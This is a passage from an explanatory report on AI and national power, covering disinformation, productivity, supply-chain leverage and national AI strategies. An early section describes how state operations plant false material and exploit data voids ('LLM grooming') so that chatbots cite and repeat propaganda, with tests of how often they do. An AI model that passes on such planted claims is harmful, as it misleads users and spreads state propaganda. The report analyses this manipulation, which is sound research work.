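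By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation when NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked them whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse. AI Overview, the summary that Google puts above its search results, cited pages that didn't mention the matter. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt argues that such answers give a false claim more authority than a social media post could. She compares them to the freelance journalists and influencers whom Russia recruited in earlier elections without revealing its role. Brandt adds that Storm-1516 may not have been targeting chatbots.

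### Planting material for chatbots to cite

Some operators may be deliberately targeting chatbots. The Pravda network is a group of websites that pose as news outlets and republish Russian claims in huge quantities. Few people read the sites, which led researchers to suspect that the content was intended for the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. They call this practice LLM grooming.

Planted material can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. A developer may collect it from the web and train the next model on it, which takes months and mixes the false claim with everything else written on the subject. The chatbot may also find it when it searches the web to answer a question, which is much faster. The Talarico accusation almost certainly arrived through search, because developers don't retrain models overnight.

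Searching the web makes a chatbot vulnerable to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A made-up story is usually in a void for its first few hours, because journalists haven't had time to debunk it. False claims about obscure subjects can stay in one for years.

Tests of how often chatbots repeat such claims give very different results:

| Test | What the researchers asked | Result |
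|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots about 15 false claims from the Pravda network | Repeated the claims in 33% of answers |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 13 prompts, 416 answers | Supported a false claim in 5% of answers |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 chatbots, 30 questions about 15 false claims | Fully debunked about three-quarters |

NewsGuard's first figure drew wide attention, including in infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Critics objected that the company hadn't published all its questions, had worded them to get past safeguards, and had counted some answers that mentioned a claim only to call it disinformation. The tests in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) were meant to distinguish grooming from data voids. Chatbots should cite Pravda sites on all kinds of questions if grooming has succeeded,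 but only on obscure ones if the cause is a data void. Of the 34 answers that cited these sites, 14 were to NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 were to similar questions about details that only Pravda sites had reported. Only four of the 34 used the sites to support a false claim.

That is fair evidence that Russia has not corrupted the models in general, though 13 prompts are few. It is weaker evidence against deliberate planting, because an operator can choose a topic that few sources cover and fill the gap itself. NewsGuard later asked Claude about a claim that 450 Ukrainians die every month trying to cross one river into Hungary to avoid the draft. The number came from a Russian operation, and 11 Pravda sites had repeated it, according to Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot*. Ukrainian officials count 70 deaths on all the country's borders since February 2022, or fewer than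 two a month. Hardly anyone else had written about deaths on that river, so a search would turn up mainly the false figure. The Pravda network has meanwhile grown from 150 sites to nearly 300.

Ordinary search is the most useful comparison, because people who don't ask a chatbot will often use search instead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above those results did so more often, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims. Google replied that such questions are rare, which is a reasonable objection to using the figures to estimate what most users see. However, many people may ask one of these questions on the day of a scandal.

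A government can also influence chatbots without planting content or running fake accounts that a platform could ban. In a study in *Nature*, models answered questions about China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers think the cause is Beijing's control of the media, which determines much of the Chinese text that models learn from. They found the same pattern for other countries with little press freedom.

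### What is known about the effect

Investigators can count posts, accounts and views, and the numbers are sometimes very large. X's head of product has alleged that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on the platform, although Ohlberg doesn't vouch for the figure. There is little evidence that this activity changed anyone's opinion. A week after the 2024 US election, NPR (2024) reported no indication that Russian, Iranian or Chinese efforts had swayed the results.

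The best direct test of whether such operations change minds predates generative AI. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from American Twitter users with the posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency that had appeared in their feeds in 2016. One percent of users, most of them strong Republicans, accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and the study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. AI could make such posts better written, but that alone wouldn't get them to undecided people.

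Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russian-linked news site that began using AI to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. This is good evidence that AI makes propaganda easier to produce without making it less persuasive. The study doesn't show how many readers came across the articles outside the experiment.

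The Talarico video reached far more people than the Chinese accounts did, so it is more likely to have had a real effect. If each of its 850,000 views had come from a different Texan voter and one in a hundred of them had switched sides, the margin would have moved by 17,000 votes. The unusually close Texas Senate race of 2018 was decided by about 215,000. A believable scandal might change more than one vote in a hundred, and the chatbots' answers reached an additional audience that nobody has counted. But many of the viewers weren't Texans, and some probably watched because they had heard the video was fake.

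Some influence operations aim to create disorder or suppress speech rather than change opinions. Himes said Russia was trying to create "a sense of chaos and anarchy". Chinese networks have buried news of protests under other posts, and fake accounts can report a critic's posts in bulk until a platform removes them. An operation that silences a dissident has succeeded even if it persuades nobody. Measuring this effect would mean tracking whose posts disappear and who stops writing, but researchers have studied it much less than persuasion.

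### Cognitive warfare

Chinese officers call some of this work "cognitive domain operations", which build on the "three warfares" (public opinion, psychological and legal) that China's armed forces adopted in 2003. Zeng Huafeng, of the National University of Defense Technology, described cognitive space as the realm of feelings, perception, understanding, beliefs and values, and called the aim "mind superiority". He named four ways to achieve it: manipulating perceptions with propaganda, cutting people off from their historical memory, changing how elites think, and taking apart the symbols of national identity. Chinese authors often say the United States uses these methods against its rivals. In an internal analysis quoted by Ohlberg, GoLaxy called intelligent propaganda "a new tool of international political struggle" and a model for future military operations.

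NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future concepts, also defines cognitive warfare broadly. Its definition covers activities, coordinated with a state's other instruments of power, that affect attitudes and behaviour by influencing, protecting or disrupting people's thinking to gain an advantage over an adversary. In a 2020 study for the alliance's Innovation Hub, François du Cluzel proposed adding a "human domain" to NATO's five operational domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace). A team from two universities wrote in *NATO Review* in 2021 that the aim is to change how people think and act as well as what they think. NATO's writers, like China's, write mostly about what the other side is doing.

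These definitions are broad enough to include forged videos, school lessons on how to spot them, and much ordinary diplomacy. They also assume that a campaign can change how a population reasons. No one has measured such an effect, and the persuasion experiments didn't test for one. The operations that investigators have caught are more modest, such as the comic strips about electricity auctions.

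### Fewer American bodies to counter it

Several US agencies used to track these operations and warn the public. The night before the 2024 election, federal law enforcement and election security agencies jointly debunked two new Russian fakes (Cassidy and Swenson, 2024, *Russia and Iran ramping up influence campaigns targeting U.S. voters*). Within a year, most of the specialised bodies had closed or shrunk.

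| Body | Work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Exposed foreign propaganda abroad | Congress let its authority lapse in December 2024; the department closed its successor in April 2025 |
| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | Investigated covert foreign influence | The attorney general disbanded it in February 2025 |
| Election security work at CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Helped state and local officials | The agency ended its work on disinformation and cut funding for a centre that shared warnings in early 2025 |
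| Foreign Malign Influence Center, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Coordinated intelligence on the subject | The director announced in August 2025 that she would close it and move its core functions elsewhere |

The Trump administration mainly argued that these bodies had helped to suppress Americans' speech. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the centre at the State Department of censorship, and Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote that disbanding the FBI's task force would free resources and prevent abuse. The concern has some basis, because foreign operators copy real domestic opinions, so an official who asks a platform to remove their posts can easily get a citizen's similar posts removed too. But this is an argument against removal requests, and much of the work was identifying foreign accounts and telling people about them.

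Experts quoted in Kiowa County Press' *Midterm elections will likely see increased effects of misinformation* (2025) expected the cuts to make the midterms harder to protect. By October 2026, sources in DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) were describing weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. They also said AI was making it cheaper for foreign operatives to produce and spread deceptive messages. The intelligence agencies were still monitoring the threat and had written the classified assessment that Congress received that month. Warner and Himes reported better access under the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton. But communication from the agencies to election officials, companies and voters had weakened.

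Private groups now do more of the work of publicly exposing influence operations. Graphika traced the Talarico video and NewsGuard tested the chatbots. Brandt, who wrote about both for the Council on Foreign Relations, used to run the intelligence office's centre on foreign influence. A quick official statement could have helped fill the data void by giving chatbots a reliable source to cite on the first day, but people would also have had to believe it. Himes and Warner were so worried about false claims from the president himself that they asked Clayton and the CIA director to be available on election day.

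## AI as a source of economic power and pressure

AI can add to a country's economic power by making it richer, which helps the government pay for missiles, cyber defences and other priorities. It can also give the country control of something others need, so that threatening to withhold it puts pressure on them. A country can have either kind of power without the other. The Netherlands, for example, has great leverage through ASML's lithography machines, regardless of how much AI raises Dutch productivity.

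### Adding up the savings

Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated the growth from AI with a formula short enough to work by hand:

*Productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving*

When AI makes a task cheaper, total output rises in proportion to that task's share of GDP. If AI makes a tenth of the economy's work 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 2 percent more with the same people and machines. Economists call this a rise in total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs.

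Acemoglu, who first circulated the paper in 2024, put the share of tasks at about 4.6 percent, because earlier research suggested that AI could affect around 20 percent of the work in the American economy and that about 23 percent of this would be worth automating within ten years. For the saving, he drew on experiments in which AI cut labour costs by about 27 percent. Labour makes up only a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4 percent. Multiplying the share of tasks by the saving gives about 0.66 percent over ten years, less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

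Doubling either input doubles the result:

| Share of tasks affected | Saving of 14.4% | Saving of 30% | Saving of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 6% | 10% |

Both of Acemoglu's inputs are probably too low now. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, and the savings estimate is based on early language models that helped people write or answer customers. Agents that carry out long tasks on their own can do more of the work. But even in the bottom right corner of the table, where AI halves the cost of every task that it could affect according to the original research, the figure is only about 1 percent a year.

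Other economists have reached higher figures. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different studies into the same formula in 2024 and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year, with a middle estimate of 0.68. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would add about 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity for a decade once most firms had adopted it. After ten years, output per hour would be 16 percent higher than without AI, compared with 7 percent under Aghion and Bunel's middle estimate.

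The formula also counts the saving when AI lets a laboratory do its present work more cheaply, but not the value of discoveries the laboratory would never have made without AI. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the most important way AI could affect the economy and argues that more use of deep learning in research could double productivity growth. Nobody has measured an effect of that size. Still, Acemoglu's figure estimates what automation saves, and is a poor guide to how much AI could add if it made science much faster.

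### What the 2026 figures can test

American productivity growth varied widely across the first three quarters of 2026. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 0.3 percent in the first quarter (Quartz, 2026), 1.4 percent in the second (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026) and 3.6 percent in the third (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026).

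Growth over a full year is a better guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the growth from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. Earlier in the year, the bureau put average growth over the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019, at 2.2 percent. If AI had already added Goldman's 1.5 points to that average, productivity would have grown by about 3.7 percent. The boom Goldman forecast hasn't arrived, but it could still come, because the forecast period begins only once AI is widely adopted.

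The figures are consistent with Acemoglu's estimate, but also with no effect at all. The bureau had just revised the average for the cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, a correction about three times the yearly gain he predicted. His estimate was also for total factor productivity, whereas these figures measure output per hour, which rises when firms buy more equipment.

Total output is no more conclusive. Business output grew at modest annual rates of 1.0 percent in the first quarter and 1.7 percent in the second. Building data centres also adds to output before anyone uses them.

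If AI is replacing workers, labour's share of income should fall. That share equals unit labour costs (pay per unit of output) divided by the price of output. Unit labour costs rose at a rate of 1.8 percent in the first quarter but fell at a rate of 0.7 percent in the third. Labour's share of business income therefore fell in the third quarter, unless prices fell just as fast. Automation would cause such a fall, but so would any quarter in which output suddenly grew faster than pay. In manufacturing, unit labour costs rose by 2.7 percent.

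### Ding's case for diffusion

Economic growth adds to a country's power over a rival only if the rival grows more slowly. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding argues that which country gains more from a technology depends mainly on how widely each one uses it. He disputes a common theory that power goes to the country that dominates the newest industries.

In the first industrial revolution, Britain pulled ahead because machines spread through many of its trades. Mechanics' institutes held evening lectures, and a large class of engineers learned enough to adapt the machines to local needs. A century later, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States took the lead in productivity by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, yet computers spread more widely in the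 American economy, especially in services, and the United States had the productivity boom of the 1990s.

Ding attributes these outcomes to what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that produce many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. He thinks the United States is better placed than China for AI because Chinese companies have been slower to adopt software. In an interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), he said the book explains how technology made Britain the economic leader, if technology was the driving force, but not everything that made it a great power.

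*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book and his reply. The reviewers largely accept his history but question how much a government can learn from it now. Daniel Drezner objects that a general-purpose technology is easy to recognise afterwards but hard to recognise in time. Ding answers that researchers can look for one early by counting how many fields of technology have patents that mention it. That helps identify AI as a general-purpose technology, but does less to answer Drezner's other objection, that the benefits take decades and few politicians will wait for them.

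David Kang offers another explanation for the Japanese case. He argues that Japan was too small to overtake the United States, while China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per person to draw level. He puts the American population in the 1990s at 350 million, but the 1990 census counted about 249 million, roughly twice Japan's population. Ding also points out that Japan's economy reached 71 percent of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65 percent for China's today. Japan's challenge was therefore real, but Kang is right that many things changed in Japan after 1990. Slow diffusion, weak reform and an ageing population would all have held Japan back, so this case can't show how much each one mattered.

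Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that governments can block diffusion at home and across borders, and ask whether AI is a special case because it can replace workers quickly and help reproduce itself.

### AI that speeds up its own development

The argument that AI differs from earlier technologies such as electricity rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. If this happens, the country that develops such AI first might extend its lead before others can copy the technology.

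The same delay matters more when AI progresses faster. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) cites an estimate that improvements in AI software are equivalent to doubling compute about every six months. Automating AI research might shorten the doubling time to one or two months. At the present pace, a follower six months behind has half the leader's effective compute. It would have an eighth if the doubling time were two months, and a sixty-fourth if it were one month.

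Sytsma built a model of two economies to find out when such a lead fades and when it lasts. Gaps in technology and in the use of AI normally shrink as the follower copies the leader. Two effects work against this. Better technology leads firms to use more AI, and heavier use provides data and experience that improve the technology. When hardware is plentiful, a lead grows even without self-improvement if

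*(effect of technology on use) × (effect of use on technology) > (fading rate of technology lead) × (fading rate of lead in use)*

If both leads fade at a rate of 0.2, or about 18 percent a year, and the two effects each have a strength of 0.9, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the leader pulls away. If the effects are only 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the follower catches up. In this model, self-improvement is therefore enough to make a lead last, but it isn't necessary, because a leader can also make its lead last by using AI more. This partly supports Ding.

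Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with randomly chosen values. The follower caught up in only 20 to 24 percent of runs, depending on the assumptions. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of runs. Lengthening the initial head start from three months to two years made such extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. In this model, whether the economies diverge depends on the feedback, and the head start affects how fast they do so.

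Those shares depend on ranges that nobody has measured, so they aren't probabilities. The ranges also favour the leader from the start. Sytsma let the strength of each of the two effects fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and at the midpoints their product is 0.25. Even if leads in use faded as fast as the model allows, leads in technology would have to halve every year to offset that. Sytsma also assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can replace any human worker and that companies can deploy reliably.

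Copying is the best reason to doubt that one country could come to dominate the world economy. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a future in which growth accelerates as an economy gets larger, so that the biggest economy keeps increasing its share. A trading bloc of all other countries would still outgrow the United States, which has about a quarter of world output. Even if AI first raised the US share above half, American companies would want to sell their AI abroad. German workers would learn from American AI how to build new robots in German factories, and both the robots and the knowledge would then be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to ban many profitable sales.

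A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that spies and engineers copy at human speed, so a country far enough into self-improvement could advance faster than they can copy it. But *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes* points out that if one company uses each model to build the next, a competitor can use the newest model to build its successor without paying for any of the earlier ones. The leader can prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but then it gives up the revenue and experience that come from wide use.

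Self-improving AI could break Ding's pattern if improvement becomes much faster than copying and the leader can afford to keep the results private. The figures for 2026 show no such break in the wider economy. But they are poorly suited to detecting one early, because faster progress inside an AI company raises national productivity only after other firms use the results.

### How interdependence becomes a weapon

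A country that leads in AI may have power over its rivals even if its economy doesn't grow faster than theirs. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) expect advanced AI to intensify both competition and coercion between nations. Much of that coercion would work through trade.

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how states can use global networks to gain power over others, a theory they called weaponised interdependence. Such networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining the system that everyone else already uses. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to exercise it, can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

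Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian service that carries payment messages between banks. Banks joined it because it was convenient, and no one designed it as a weapon. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, and Iran found it much harder to collect payment for its oil.

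Writers sometimes stretch the term to cover any use of American power. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) counts a US visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, as an example. A visa ban may be coercive, but it doesn't cut its target off from a hub on which everyone depends.

### The levers along the AI supply chain

Every stage of the AI supply chain involves the kind of dependence that Ding and Dafoe described in the case of Chilean nitrates. The stages differ in who could cut off supply and how long the victim could manage without it.

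| Stage | Main suppliers | Who could cut others off | When it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | The Netherlands; the United States, through American parts | Over years, as new factories go unbuilt |
| Chip design | NVIDIA; design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | The United States | Over months or years, with the next generation |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan; the United States, through American equipment | Within months, when new orders fail to arrive |
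| Memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and the United States | Within months |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | The United States | Within minutes |
| Rare earths | Chinese refiners | China | Within weeks or months, depending on stocks |

A buyer cut off from new sales keeps the machines and chips it already has. A factory can go on using an ASML machine as long as it can get spare parts and service, and a data centre's processors keep working after their maker loses an export licence. But if the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, a country that can't add to its present stock will have a quarter as much compute relative to those runs after one year, and a sixteenth after two. It could still run chatbots for its ministries, but it would soon be unable to train a frontier model.

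Renting computing services is riskier than owning them, because a cloud provider can close an account at once. In July 2025 the American company Microsoft cut off email and office services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, to comply with European Union sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

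Cloud services are also the clearest case of the panopticon effect. The provider can see who is renting thousands of processors and for how long, and a 2018 American law lets courts order American providers to hand over data they store abroad. A government can get this information without cutting off the customer, who may never find out.

Several governments share control of the other stages, so none can count on using them without the others. Washington can restrict ASML's sales because the machines contain American parts, but it prefers Dutch cooperation. ASML in turn depends on German mirrors and lasers. Forethought notes that no country, including the United States, could make advanced chips by itself without a heavy loss of output at first. An American cut-off that angered the Dutch, South Koreans and Taiwanese at once could damage American AI more than it damaged the target.

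### Rare earths as the counter-lever

China's strongest lever is at the other end of the supply chain, in rare earths. These are 17 metals, most of them fairly common in the ground but difficult to separate from one another. China does about 90 percent of the world's rare earth refining and makes a similar share of the strongest permanent magnets.

AI hardware needs rare earths in small amounts. Rare-earth magnets position the heads in hard drives and turn cooling fans. Manufacturers coat the inside of chip-making equipment with yttrium compounds to protect it from plasma, and erbium amplifies the light in long fibre-optic cables. The United States imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth metals and compounds in 2024, less than the price of one top-of-the-range ASML machine, but losing them could do damage out of proportion to that sum.

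In 2025, China and the United States each restricted exports that the other depended on. In April, days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week. In late May, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after the two governments reached a deal that included faster Chinese licences for rare earths.

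China went much further that October, adding five more elements to its controls and claiming authority over products made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of their value. It would review applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. The rules resembled American rules that cover foreign products made with American technology. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. At the end of the month he and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce, in which China suspended the October rules for a year and the United States suspended a rule extending its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

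China's controls on rare earths worked, at least in the short run. They won concessions within weeks, which years of Chinese complaints about American policy had not done. They also gave every buyer a reason to find other suppliers. When China withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat, Japan responded by financing Lynas, an Australian mining company. Over the following decade or so, Japan reduced China's share of its supply from about 90 percent to about 60 percent.

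That progress took years and left most of the dependence in place. Refining uses established chemistry, and other countries abandoned it partly because it is dirty and earns little, so they can resume it if someone pays. An equivalent of ASML's machine would take much more invention. China's lever therefore probably works faster than the American ones and loses its effect sooner, though that does little for buyers who need dysprosium next month.

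### Exporting the whole package

A state can also try to make other countries depend on its technology. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete packages of American AI, made up of chips, data storage, cloud services, models, security and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government can help with finance and diplomacy for those it selects. The order's stated aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

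The strategy assumes that the first supplier will be hard to replace. Suppose a foreign health ministry pays $100 million a year for an American package, and a Chinese rival offers the same for $80 million. If moving the records, rewriting the software and retraining the staff would cost $60 million, the ministry would need three years of savings to recover the expense. Many officials would keep the American package. Each extra customer also brings in revenue and experience that the supplier can use to improve its AI models, one of the feedbacks in Sytsma's model.

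Selling also gives a government more future leverage than refusing to sell. If Washington threatens to cut off supply, a country whose hospitals run on an American cloud has far more to lose than one that never had American chips. But this leverage is hard to reconcile with the sales pitch, because companies must promise permanent access to a service that is strategically valuable to their government partly because it can be withdrawn. One well-publicised cut-off could convince every other customer that it is risky to depend on a foreign supplier, as Japan learned with rare earths.

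Some layers of the package are also harder to switch than others. A customer replaces its chips every few years anyway and can reconsider the supplier then. It can often swap one language model for another in a few weeks if its software was built to allow that. The cloud service that holds its data is much harder to leave.

China has tried to attract users differently. According to the Bennett School, it emphasises open models and applications, and its earlier spending on infrastructure abroad gives it leverage over many African and Central Asian economies. Nobody can switch off a downloaded open-weight model, which appeals to buyers that have seen both governments apply economic pressure. China can still gain influence, because engineers who learn on a Chinese model may later buy Chinese cloud services and eventually Chinese chips.

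### Why middle powers want AI of their own

Many governments have responded by seeking "sovereign AI". *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines this sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and compares it to air power. A country that buys fighter jets may have a strong air force, but it depends on the seller for parts and for the next generation of jets.

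One proposed measure of sovereignty is the fraction of a country's compute that comes from sovereign sources, with a similar fraction for frontier models. This simple measure can mislead because it ignores how much compute the country has in total. A country that rents eight of its ten units of compute abroad scores 0.2. If it cancelled the foreign contracts, its score would rise to 1, even though it would have lost four-fifths of its computing power. The score also depends on what "sovereign" means. A national data centre full of NVIDIA processors counts in full if ownership is enough, but hardly at all if the country must be able to make the chips.

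Almost no country can afford sovereignty by the stricter standard. Clancy and Naugle describe the costs as enormous, and they include electricity, water, data and skilled workers as well as chips. A shortage of any one of these limits the use of the others. Owning the equipment also creates risks, because an adversary can attack it. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's use of drones against data centres, which are large, fixed and hard to hide.

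The Bennett School takes a more modest view of what middle powers need, a group in which it includes nearly all rich and middle-income countries except the United States and China. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods is in components, so hardly any country can be fully independent. The School advises governments to find out exactly where their countries depend on foreign suppliers and to prepare alternatives there. It argues that governments have at least some options in most parts of the AI supply chain. Supporting open-source models would reduce dependence on the leading foreign companies, and public bodies could consider dependence when they choose what to buy.

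Vietnam comes close to this. It backs a national technology company, FPT, and research on Vietnamese-language models, while keeping foreign partners and letting talent, data and computing cross its borders. India has built public digital infrastructure and sells it to other countries. Britain has strong research and useful expertise in finance and regulation, but the Bennett School finds that British policies conflict. The government wants British AI companies to grow but has signalled that it will be less strict with the dominant technology firms they compete against.

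Partial sovereignty mostly gives a government time to respond if a foreign supplier withdraws. If it owns some processors and keeps a copy of a good open-weight model, it can keep essential services running. It would fall behind the frontier within a year or two, but it could use that time to negotiate or find another supplier. This costs far less than training a national rival to the best American models, and it may give a tax office or a hospital all the independence it needs. But a government that wants the newest model for its armed forces or cyber defences will still have to choose whom to depend on.

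## How governments and analysts describe AI's importance

A government that treats AI as a matter of national power still has to decide what kind of problem it is. This framing, or way of describing the issue, makes some policies look natural and others out of place. For example, three months of safety testing is lost time if AI is framed as a race, but may be the most useful part of the project if AI is framed as a danger that rivals share.

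Governments describe AI's importance in official strategies. These documents are good evidence of what a government wants its ministries, companies and rivals to hear, but weaker evidence of what it believes or does.

### The official strategies

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They thought China could take the lead within a decade. They wanted American armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025, and American chip-making to stay two generations ahead of China's. They wrote at length about dangers such as disinformation, hacking, engineered pathogens and surveillance by authoritarian states. They also wrote that the contest was not like the space race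 and that AI was not even comparable to electricity.

Four years later, the White House again compared AI to the space race. Its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that the United States must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments, cites the American victory in space and predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) notes that the opponent is China.

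In its plan, the White House presents regulation that slows companies down as a prominent danger, but it also wants agencies to test whether frontier models could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons. It calls for research into why models behave as they do, partly because armed forces can't rely on unpredictable systems. It also told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation from its guide to AI risks.

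The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), published that December, covers AI much more briefly. MeriTalk reports that one of the country's "core, vital interests" in the strategy is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, "drive the world forward". ANSI (2025), which coordinates voluntary industrial standards in the United States, highlighted the same sentence. This interest is the last of five, after others that concern the Western Hemisphere, Europe and the Middle East. Al Majalla's *The NSS reflects the growing utility of technology* describes technology as the foundation of power in the strategy, which is a strong claim to base on a few passages.

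The White House published a companion document, the *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), in August 2026. According to Lawfare, its first pillar includes keeping a technological advantage on the battlefield, with AI and autonomy as a priority alongside undersea and space technology. Within 13 months, the administration had described success as having the largest AI ecosystem, spreading American standards and achieving military superiority. These goals can conflict, since selling AI to as many countries as possible spreads American standards but may strengthen other countries' militaries.

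China's State Council, or cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The council called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition. Its goal was for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. American officials have often cited that goal as evidence of a race. The council also proposed using AI in hospitals, courts and factories, and warned of lost jobs and invasions of privacy.

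In August 2025, China's State Council issued a policy called "AI+", which measures success by how widely AI is used. It aims for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets are close to quotas, although it is unclear how officials will measure adoption. The policy lists opaque models, made-up answers and discrimination by algorithms as risks. Two months later, in its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–30), the Communist Party told officials to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications. It also called for extraordinary measures to make China self-reliant in chips and basic software. The proposals present AI as a competition over applications and self-reliance, and don't mention superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

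None of these Chinese texts names the United States as the rival. *AI Empowerment of National Security*, by Zhu Qichao of the Chinese armed forces' National University of Defense Technology, comes closer. Zhu writes that "certain major powers" use AI to maintain their hegemony, and most of his examples of AI in war and intelligence are American. He expects AI to widen the gap between strong and weak states, and technological dependence to make the weak less secure. Zhu was writing as a scholar, not setting policy, but his essay suggests how Chinese readers may understand official phrases about self-reliance.

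The European Commission emphasises sovereignty. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 and Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, it describes AI as a source of competitiveness that Europe uses too little and too often buys from abroad. The Commission wants European companies and public services to use AI, as far as possible on infrastructure that Europe controls, but it does not specify how much control is enough. It names no rival, probably because the suppliers it most depends on are in an allied country.

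Britain, a middle power with strong AI research, published an AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote it, wanted the country to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker" and proposed a new government unit to secure a British stake in frontier AI. To succeed on these terms, Britain needs enough companies and expertise of its own to have some say in how the technology develops, but it doesn't have to beat other countries.

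| Text | What AI is | Rival | Success | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commission, 2021 | A technology that will reorganise the world | China, then Russia | Armed forces ready by 2025; a lead in chips | Hostile use, surveillance, unsafe systems |
| US Action Plan, 2025 | The prize in a race | China | The largest ecosystem | Regulation, hostile use |
| US National Security Strategy, 2025 | One of several decisive technologies | China, mainly as an economic competitor | The world uses American technology and standards | Theft of technology, fragile supply chains |
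| China's plan, 2017 | A strategic technology and engine of growth | None named | The main centre of innovation by 2030 | Falling behind, lost jobs, loss of privacy |
| China's AI+ policy and Five-Year Plan proposals, 2025 | A tool for every industry and public service | None named | 90 percent adoption by 2030; self-reliance | Foreign dependence, unreliable models |
| EU plans, 2025 | A source of competitiveness | None named | Wide use on infrastructure Europe controls | Foreign dependence, slow adoption |
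| British plan, 2025 | A source of growth and better public services | None named | A stake in frontier AI | Becoming only a customer |

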